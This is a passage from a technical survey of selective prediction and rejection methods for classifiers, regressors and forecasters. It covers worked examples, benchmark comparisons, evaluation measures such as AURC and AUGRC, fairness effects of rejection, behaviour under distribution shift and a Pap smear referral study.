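ρ̂(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)·ℓᵢ / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The kernel k is largest when xᵢ equals x. Suppose three validation cases have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and squared errors of 1, 4 and 10. The estimate is 3.9/1.5 = 2.6, which exceeds c = 2, so the model rejects x. This kernel rejector works with any regressor because it needs only the regressor's errors.

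Residuals from the training data would be too small, because h was fitted to those answers. In the nearest-neighbour version of the plug-in method, each training case is one of its own k neighbours. If the mean and the noise variance σ² are the same throughout the neighbourhood, the squared residual averages (1 − 1/k)σ², while the squared error on a new case averages (1 + 1/k)σ². At k = 5 these are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ². The difference disappears as k grows, and if the rejection rate is fixed in advance, a factor that is the same for every x doesn't change which cases are rejected.

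In linear regression the harm is greater, because training residuals can reverse the ranking of inputs by expected error. Let q = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, which measures how unusual x is compared with the training inputs. If the true relation is linear and the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the squared residual of a training case at x averages (1 − q)σ², while the squared error of a new case there averages (1 + q)σ². The most unusual inputs have, on average, the smallest training residuals and the largest errors on new cases, so a rejector fitted to the training residuals would accept the cases it should reject first.

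Measuring errors on held-out validation cases leaves fewer cases for fitting h. Li and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

### The test with a rejection budget

Li and colleagues compared joint and two-stage training on eight small datasets from the UCI repository, with ten repetitions each. All regressors were networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. Both two-stage versions trained this layer on ordinary regression with all cases and then kept it fixed. One version then added SelectiveNet's prediction and selection heads, while the other added a small output part that predicts the squared error. The test did not include the kernel rejector.

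The table gives the squared error on accepted cases with a rejection budget of 30%:

| Dataset | SelectiveNet | Fixed layer, SelectiveNet heads | Fixed layer, error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 45.2 | 35.9 | 33.4 |
| Parkinsons | 12.1 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| Airfoil | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Energy | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| Housing | 6.01 | 6.03 | 6.75 |
| Forest fires | 2.44 | 2.30 | 2.22 |
| Solar | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
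| Wine | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The version with the error predictor did much better than SelectiveNet on Parkinsons and clearly worse on Airfoil. Its lead on Concrete is less certain, because SelectiveNet's error there had a standard deviation of 18 across repetitions. Its low errors on Wine and Forest fires are weak evidence in its favor, since it rejected about 40% of cases on both.

Li and colleagues conclude that SelectiveNet performs well because of its architecture, in which the rejector uses features learned for prediction, and not because of joint training. The closest test of this view is the comparison with SelectiveNet's own heads, which covered eight datasets at budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. SelectiveNet had the lower error in 13 of the 24 settings, the version with the fixed layer in 9, and they tied in 2. Joint training of the shared layer therefore made little difference overall,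 though it helped on Airfoil at every budget. In the tests by Rubi and Katz, however, freezing the shared layers before training a selection head worsened results on most datasets.

On Parkinsons, the gain comes from the type of rejector. With the same fixed layer, SelectiveNet's heads had nearly twice the error of the version that predicts squared errors. The test didn't include an error predictor trained jointly with the regressor, so it's unknown whether that combination would have done better still. The paper also doesn't report the networks' errors without rejection, which would show how much of each difference comes from the predictor. It describes the error predictor's data once as validation data and once as training data, which matters for the reasons above.

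The version with SelectiveNet's heads isn't purely two-stage either. Li and colleagues trained its prediction and selection heads jointly, using SelectiveNet's loss, so the last layer of the predictor adapted to the rejector. SelectiveNet itself has an auxiliary head that fits all cases. The two designs differ only in how much of the network the rejector influences.

### The test with a fixed cost

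The kernel rejector took part in a second test, with rejection costs of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2. Li and colleagues report that it had a lower loss than rejecting everything on every dataset, which no other method achieved. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, whose team includes one of the authors of the earlier paper, ran the public code again on the same datasets and got much weaker results. They also tried all 16 combinations of four regressors with four methods for estimating the conditional risk. These are rejection losses at c = 2:

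| Dataset | Kernel rejector, 2024 paper | Kernel rejector, 2026 rerun | SelectiveNet | Network, then random forest | Random forest for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1.75 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Parkinsons | 1.51 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| Airfoil | 1.50 | 2.02 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Energy | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Housing | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
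| Forest fires | 1.06 | 2.13 | 2.17 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Solar | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Wine | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The 2024 figures look too good. On Concrete at c = 2, the kernel rejector reportedly rejected 80% of cases, which implies a squared error of about 0.75 on the other 20%. The same kind of network had errors in the thirties and forties at the budgets above. If the errors were normal with a mean square of 45, a rejector that could see each test case's actual error and rejected exactly those with a squared error above c would have losses of 0.19, 0.47, 0.92 and 1.78 at the four costs. The published losses are 0.19, 0.47, 0.92 and 1.75. A very narrow kernel would produce this pattern on cases whose own errors were included in its average. The paper describes a separate test set, so the cause is unclear, but the rerun's results are safer to rely on.

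Vasilyev and colleagues report that a network followed by a random forest matched or beat SelectiveNet in 27 of 32 settings. But in 16 of the 32, the loss of this combination equalled the rejection cost c to two decimals, so it did no better than rejecting everything. On Concrete, where even the best regressor had a mean squared error of 33, hardly any cases are worth accepting at a rejection cost of 2, and SelectiveNet lost because it accepted a few. SelectiveNet's figures are also identical to those in the 2024 paper, where the networks trained on 70% of the data, while the new regressors trained on 50%.

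Random forests usually gave the best estimates of the conditional risk, and better estimates mostly meant lower rejection losses. For one network on the Energy data, estimating the risk with a random forest instead of linear regression cut the average error of the estimates from 6.74 to 2.21 and the rejection loss at c = 2 from 1.65 to 1.32. But a small network had a slightly lower average error than linear regression (6.53) and a higher rejection loss (1.97). This can happen because an error affects the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of c, while the average includes all errors.

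The regressor again mattered more than the rejector. On Energy, using a random forest as the regressor reduced the loss at c = 2 to between 0.32 and 0.34 with any of the four risk estimators. On Concrete, Parkinsons, Airfoil and Energy, the forest had a lower squared error without rejecting any cases than SelectiveNet had in the budget test after rejecting 30%. The Parkinsons result should be treated with some caution because the 5,875 recordings come from only 42 people. If the random splits put recordings of the same person in both training and test data, the forest may be predicting partly by identifying the person.

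For classification, Vasilyev and colleagues compared estimating the conditional risk directly, by regression on the classifier's losses, with calculating it from class probabilities. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and a weak classifier whose average loss was 1.30. Estimates calculated from a stronger network's class probabilities were off by 0.28 on average, while the best direct regression was off by 1.09.

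### Forecasts over several time steps

A forecast often covers many future steps, and a model can reject some of them and keep the rest. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, keep the accepted steps together, because a forecast with gaps is hard to use. They derive the best rule for three kinds of rejection, given a forecaster and a coverage floor:

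- Full abstention accepts or rejects the whole forecast. The best rule accepts it when the conditional risks of all steps add up to less than a threshold.
- Partial abstention accepts the steps from the first one up to some end point. The best end point minimises the sum of the accepted steps' risks minus a reward γ for each of them.
- Interval abstention minimises the same quantity but may also choose the starting point.

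Suppose a traffic forecast covers the five hours after a crash, with conditional risks of 6, 2, 1, 1 and 4, and γ is 3. Partial abstention accepts the first four hours, for a total of 10 − 12 = −2. It has to include the first hour, where the risk is twice the reward, in order to accept hours two to four, where the risk is below the reward. Interval abstention accepts only hours two to four, for a total of 4 − 9 = −5.

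In practice, the rules use estimated variances instead of conditional risks. Stradiotti and colleagues train one recurrent network with two heads that output a forecast and a variance for every step. They then set the threshold or γ on separate calibration series, without needing the future values. At coverages from 0.70 to 0.95, full abstention had a lower selective risk than three other uncertainty measures on 22 of 24 datasets. It lowered the risk by 14% on average compared with using the widths of conformal or quantile intervals. Partial abstention lowered it by another 7%, and interval abstention by a further 2%. The last gain is small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best interval mostly starts at the first step.

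Stradiotti and colleagues call their training joint, but the loss contains no rejection cost and no coverage target, and the designer sets the rejection rule afterwards. By that standard it is a plug-in method. The variance head still influences the forecaster, through the shared layers and through the loss. For a forecast h and an estimated variance v at one step, the loss is

v^β · ( ½ ln v + (y − h)²/(2v) )

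where training treats the factor v^β as a constant. The squared error therefore has a weight proportional to v^(β−1). They use β = 0.5, so a step with four times the estimated variance gets half the weight. The forecaster learns less from the steps that the model will probably reject, which is the aim of joint training. It also takes on a milder form of the risk described for joint training. If the forecast is badly off where the noise is low, the variance head will report a high variance there, and the correction will be slower. At β = 1 the squared errors have equal weights and only the shared layers connect the two tasks.

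### A rejector that never sees the forecast

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) uses a rejector that is a separate model from the forecaster. The rejector predicts how large the forecast error will be from features of a short window of recent observations, such as trend and variability, so it can reject a case before anyone runs the forecaster. It is trained on the errors of forecasts for periods that the forecaster had not yet seen, which avoids the problem with training residuals.

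The rejector predicts the rank of an error among all errors in the same series, not its size. Ranks don't depend on a series' units, so a rejector trained on one collection can work on another. But they don't show which series are easier to forecast. Suppose a forecast in a calm series has an expected error of 2%, which is at that series' 60th percentile, and a forecast in a volatile series has an expected error of 30%, which is at that series' 40th. The rejector will reject the forecast in the calm series first. A rank also can't be compared with a rejection cost c.

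On new forecasts from the collections used for training, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks was between 0.71 and 0.90. The rejector did worse on other collections, but further training on some of their earlier data improved its rankings in every case. For monthly tourism data, one forecasting network had an average relative error of 0.288 without rejection. With a target of rejecting 20% of forecasts, the adapted rejector lowered the error to 0.249, and a perfect ranking would have lowered it to 0.214. Rejecting by the width of prediction intervals raised the error to 0.304. Rejecting by a simple measure of how much recent errors had varied lowered it to 0.255, close to the learned rejector's result.

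Inácio and colleagues leave joint training of the forecaster and the rejector to future work. Neither their method nor that of Stradiotti and colleagues has a separate check for inputs unlike the training data. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) applies such a check first, then uses ambiguity rejection only on inputs that pass.

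## How the methods compare, and where rejectors fail

Papers often report a method's error on accepted cases, but that figure alone can't rank two methods that reject at different rates. In the patient example, rejecting the middling cases as well as the hard ones cut the selective risk from 6.9% to 2.0%. The same change lowered the rejection loss at c = 0.1 but raised it at c = 0.2.

A fair comparison fixes either the coverage or the rejection cost c. If two methods have different coverage, one is better at every c only if it answers more cases and makes no more errors in total.

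### How much a confident error should count

AURC averages selective risk over all coverages, so it does not require choosing a threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. It fails one of their five requirements for a summary measure, which is that the measure should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same.

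They measure ranking by AUROC, here the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence. A small example with ten cases shows the problem:

| Model | Confidence ranks of the errors (1 = most confident) | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| B | 4, 5 and 7 | 70% | 0.48 | 0.242 | 0.155 |

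Model A is more accurate and ranks its answers slightly better, but model B has the lower AURC. A single error at the top of A's ranking accounts for nearly all of its AURC.

The last column is the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. Generalized risk counts accepted errors as a share of all cases, so it equals coverage times selective risk. If a is the accuracy without rejection, the area is

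AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This is the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first is an error and has higher confidence than the second. An error's weight rises in proportion to its confidence rank, as in the SELE loss of Franc and colleagues, so the most confident error counts only about twice as much as an average one.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, AURC rated a score based on random dropout above the Deep Gamblers score, although Deep Gamblers came with higher accuracy and a better ranking. A few very confident errors among the 446 caused the reversal, and the photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabeled.

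AUGRC has the opposite weakness, because low coverages have little influence on it. A user who wants only the three most confident answers is better served by model B, which gets all three right, than by A, which gets one wrong. If the user knows which range of coverages matters, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area only over that range.

### Matching the measure to the decision

If the user isn't sure of the rejection cost c, the natural measure is the rejection loss averaged over the plausible costs. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) call a measure decision-aligned if it always ranks models in the same order as some weighted average of this kind.

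Take a regression model that outputs a prediction h and a variance v, and accepts when v is at most c. For one case, the rejection loss is c at every cost below v and (y − h)² at every cost above it. Multiplying by 1/c² and integrating over all costs from a small ε upwards gives

ln(v/ε) + (y − h)²/v

This is twice the usual Gaussian log loss plus a constant. Evaluating with the log loss therefore means averaging over rejection costs with weights of 1/c². These weights favour low costs, so the range from 1 to 2 gets ten times the total weight of the range from 10 to 20. Mean squared error corresponds to an infinite cost, at which the model never rejects.

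Schneider and colleagues prove that calibration error and several ranking measures don't match any choice of weights. A case's contribution to the rejection loss depends only on its own prediction, but its rank also depends on the other cases. The same argument rules out AURC and AUGRC. But it assumes that the user compares the model's stated variance directly with c. A designer who sets the threshold on held-out data can correct for a variance that is too high or too low everywhere, and then a good ranking is enough.

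The confidence score should also match the decision. For programs that identify molecules from mass spectra, Jürgens and colleagues found that uncertainty about the ranking of candidate molecules was the best basis for rejection when the goal was to retrieve the right molecule. Uncertainty about the molecule's substructures worked better when the goal was to predict those accurately.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

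*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* compares 18 methods on 20 image and 24 tabular datasets, at seven coverage targets from 0.70 to 0.99. To make datasets comparable, it divides each method's selective risk by that of always predicting the most common class. The table gives the two best methods and some of the worst:

| Method | Two classes, coverage 0.99 | Two classes, coverage 0.70 | More classes, coverage 0.99 | More classes, coverage 0.70 |
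|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, highest class probability | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, highest class probability | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Second model that predicts the loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| SELE | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |

The ensemble trains ten networks from different starting points and averages their highest class probabilities. It ranked first at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were always statistically indistinguishable from it. Learned rejectors did not beat a simple confidence threshold on one ordinary network, which had the second-lowest average error. Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet and three methods that train a separate confidence model were each significantly worse than the leaders at least once.

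SelectiveNet was no longer on that list when it kept its training loss but rejected inputs using the highest class probability instead of its selection head. Feng and colleagues had also found that the selection head is the weak part. The poor results of SELE and the loss predictor are harder to interpret because both trained the classifier on only half of the training data and used the other half for the rejector. A weaker classifier may explain much of their error.

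The benchmark resampled the test cases but trained each network on a single split, so its statistical tests don't include the variation between training runs. It also used one network design per dataset, and on tabular data tree-based models usually do better than any of these networks.

Most methods came close to their coverage targets, but not all stayed within strict risk limits. The benchmark applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for certifying a limit with 99.9% confidence. At the strictest limit, the actual risk averaged 0.32 times the limit for the ensemble but 2.97 times for the loss predictor. If the guarantee were valid, risk would almost never exceed the limit by so much. Perhaps the program used thresholds it had failed to certify, or some test results came from only a few accepted cases.

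### The gap to a perfect ranking

A perfect ranking would accept every right answer before any wrong one. If h has accuracy a, this ranking makes no errors up to coverage a, and beyond that its selective accuracy is a divided by coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* defines the selective-classification gap as the difference between this ideal and a real model's selective accuracy. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

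The gap is rarely zero, even for the best possible pair. In the patient example, a is 0.865, so at a coverage of 0.8 the perfect ranking has a selective risk of zero. The best rejector accepts the easy and middling patients and has a selective risk of 0.069. If h is Bayes-optimal, this whole gap comes from noise, since no one can tell from the test results which middling patients will get a wrong answer. A rejector that couldn't tell middling patients from hard ones would have a selective risk of 0.106, and the extra 0.04 or so would be ranking error.

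The paper names five sources of the gap:

- label noise, which causes errors even for the Bayes-optimal predictor;
- limited capacity, which makes h worse than that predictor on accepted cases;
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases for the given h;
- statistical error from a finite test set, of order √(ln(1/δ)/n);
- everything else, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

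It proves that their sum is an upper limit on the gap, but the sum doesn't divide the gap into shares. The first two sources, as described here, already add up to the selective risk, which is at least as large as the gap. Adding the ranking error counts some errors twice. (The printed formula for limited capacity doesn't fit its description either, because it gives zero for a two-class model that always answers "positive".) The list is still useful for finding out what to fix, and the experiments vary four of the sources in turn:

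| Source | What the experiments changed | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | the overlap of two synthetic classes; the level of disagreement among people who labelled photographs | more noise widened it |
| Limited capacity | the model, from logistic regression or a small network to large image networks | more capacity narrowed it |
| Ranking | the confidence score, for three network designs | ensembles of five networks narrowed it most |
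| Distribution shift | rotated or stretched synthetic data; corrupted photographs; tissue images from another hospital | stronger shift widened it |

In a smaller test with the language model Gemma 3, moving from 4 to 12 billion parameters lowered the excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter that the paper calls noisiest. These quarters are based on agreement between people and language models, so the "noisy" quarter may contain many questions that have a clear answer but are hard for a model. This makes capacity and noise difficult to separate in this test.

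### Why rescaling confidence doesn't help

Calibration methods often replace each confidence s with φ(s), where φ is an increasing function. This preserves the ranking of cases by confidence, so the most confident 80%, for example, are the same cases as before, with the same errors. The selective risk at every coverage and the gap therefore stay the same.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all class scores by one number T before the softmax. With two classes this never changes how cases rank by their highest probability, but with three it can, because that probability also depends on how the remainder is split between the other two classes. In the paper's example, the scores (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) give highest probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second case moves ahead. Such swaps require closely matched scores, and in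 the experiments temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Methods that put confidences into a few bins can do harm by creating ties between cases that the original score could separate.

Rescaling does help a user who sets the threshold from the cost of rejection, c. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to cases it gets right 85% of the time. At c = 0.1, Chow's rule accepts confidences above 0.9, so it wrongly accepts these cases. Calibration lowers their confidence to 0.85, and the rule then rejects them. The risk–coverage curve stays the same, but the threshold now selects the right point on it.

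The paper also proposes a test of whether a separate rejector is worth training. It trains a small second network on held-out cases to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If this network predicts errors no better than the classifier's own confidence, a rejector using the same features can add little. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost nothing as training went on. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, it clearly outperformed a single network's confidence, but not an ensemble's.

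### Groups for which rejection works worse

A risk–coverage curve shows average performance across all groups in the data. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) plotted a separate curve for each group in five datasets where models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. In one of these, MultiNLI, the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, and the shortcut is the presence of negation words. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

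On CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour from photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model rejected more. Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Rejection removes cases with margins near zero. Suppose margins in one group are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Rejecting all cases with a confidence below 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. If the margins in another group are centred on −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because that group's confident answers are more often wrong than right. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of symmetric distributions, rejection helps groups whose accuracy starts above 50% and harms those that start below.

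A model may fail on the group that matters most. In one set of chest X-rays, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, many patients with fluid also have a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

Jones and colleagues remedied the problem by training the predictor to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, which made accuracy similar across groups before any rejection. The same confidence threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group as well. This method needs group labels during training, but it doesn't require training the predictor and rejector together.

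A model can also reject one class more often than another. The deep-network benchmark examined seven datasets in which the rarer class makes up at most a quarter of cases. At a coverage target of 0.70, the rarer class's share of the cases SelectiveNet accepted was only 0.375 times its share of all cases. At that ratio and coverage, if 100 of 1,000 patients were sick, the model would reject about 74 of the sick patients but only a quarter of the healthy ones. Eleven of the 18 methods had a ratio below 0.5. Only two kept it near 1, and both limit rejection to preserve the ranking of the two classes. Rejecting more of the rarer class can be correct under 0–1 loss, since rare classes are often harder to recognise. But if most of the patients referred to a doctor are sick, the doctor may start to treat a referral as a diagnosis.

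### The same problem in regression

In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when predicting annual medical expenses. Rejecting the cases with the highest estimated variance lowered the squared error for women, the larger group in the data, and raised it for men.

In their synthetic example, y is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The noise variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂ for 90% of people and 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂) for the rest. The model doesn't know who belongs to which group, so its variance estimate mostly follows the majority. A high x₂ then leads to rejection even though it means low noise for the minority. These are the squared errors of the best predictor at a coverage of 0.2:

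| Rejection based on | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (coverage 1) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| variance given x₁ and x₂ | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.061 |
| variance given x₁ only | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

When the rejector does not use x₂, both groups benefit from rejection. Shah and colleagues call the resulting increase in overall error slight, but at this coverage it is nearly 40%.

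They require that no group's error rise as coverage falls, and prove that a model meets this condition if the mean and variance of y, given the model's features, are the same in every group. Their two training methods add a penalty that pushes the learned features towards this property or a stricter version of it. Both methods need group labels during training but not when the model is used. The theorem uses the same features for the predictor and the rejector, which can make predictions less accurate. In the synthetic example, removing x₂ from the predictor as well would add 0.083 to each group's squared error, so it is better there to remove x₂ only from the rejector.

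### When the new cases are different

Confidence scores are often unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, where rejection should be most useful. The deep-network benchmark tested image models on images of random pixels, all of which they should have rejected. No method did so on every dataset. The best method, which rejects when the averaged output of an ensemble has high entropy, accepted 22% of the random images on average. When the models were trained on one set of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the random images.

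*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that output 95% prediction intervals on seven regression datasets. It compared random splits with two levels of distribution shift. At the harder level, the models had to predict, for example, the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, or winter readings from an air-quality sensor after training on earlier months.

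On random splits, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval averaged between 40% and 75%, with no systematic difference in how the methods ranked. Tree-based intervals stopped changing outside the training range. Ensembles made their intervals too narrow but still ranked their errors correctly, so they could be useful to someone who rejects a fixed share of cases.

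The twelfth method can reject a case by returning an infinite interval. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs, and rejects when too few do. On the cases it answered, close to 95% of its intervals contained the true value, but it rejected 85% of cases under hard shift, and 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues regard this as a legitimate response, since the calibration data contain almost no information about such inputs. However, on the few concrete samples the method answered, only 67% of its intervals contained the true value. It also can't detect a change in the relation between input and answer if the inputs look familiar.

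Tuning on validation data from the original distribution didn't help under hard shift either. Improvements on that data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift. A designer who expects such a shift therefore can't use ordinary validation results to choose between methods.

### Referring Pap smears to a specialist

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, studied a program that labels cervical cells as normal or abnormal and refers uncertain ones to a specialist. They used 917 images of single cells and compared the better of two small networks with the average of both:

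| | Single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Highest coverage without an error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal, without rejection | 10 | 14 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The second row matters most for a laboratory. The specialist would have to examine about 749 of the 917 cells with the single network, but about 249 with the average of two, before the program's remaining answers were free of errors. The 14 missed abnormal cells would all be among those 249, so the higher number of misses would do no harm at that threshold. Because of the calibration error, the laboratory should set the threshold from held-out results and not take a stated confidence of 99% literally.

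Albzour and Lam took the 72.8% from the test results themselves, so it isn't guaranteed for new patients. If a laboratory had tried 917 thresholds fixed in advance and found one with 668 accepted cells and no errors, it could claim with 95% confidence only that the selective risk is below about 1.5%. The 72.8% also depends entirely on the single most confident error. An error at the position where the single network made its first error adds about 0.0018 to AURC, which is most of the difference between the two models. However, AURC was lower in all five test folds, so one misclassified cell can't explain the whole improvement.

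Another obstacle is that 74% of the cells in this dataset are abnormal, whereas the great majority of slides in a screening programme are normal. Coverage and selective risk would both change with the mix of cases, so the laboratory would need to measure the curve again on its own slides and count missed abnormalities separately from false alarms.
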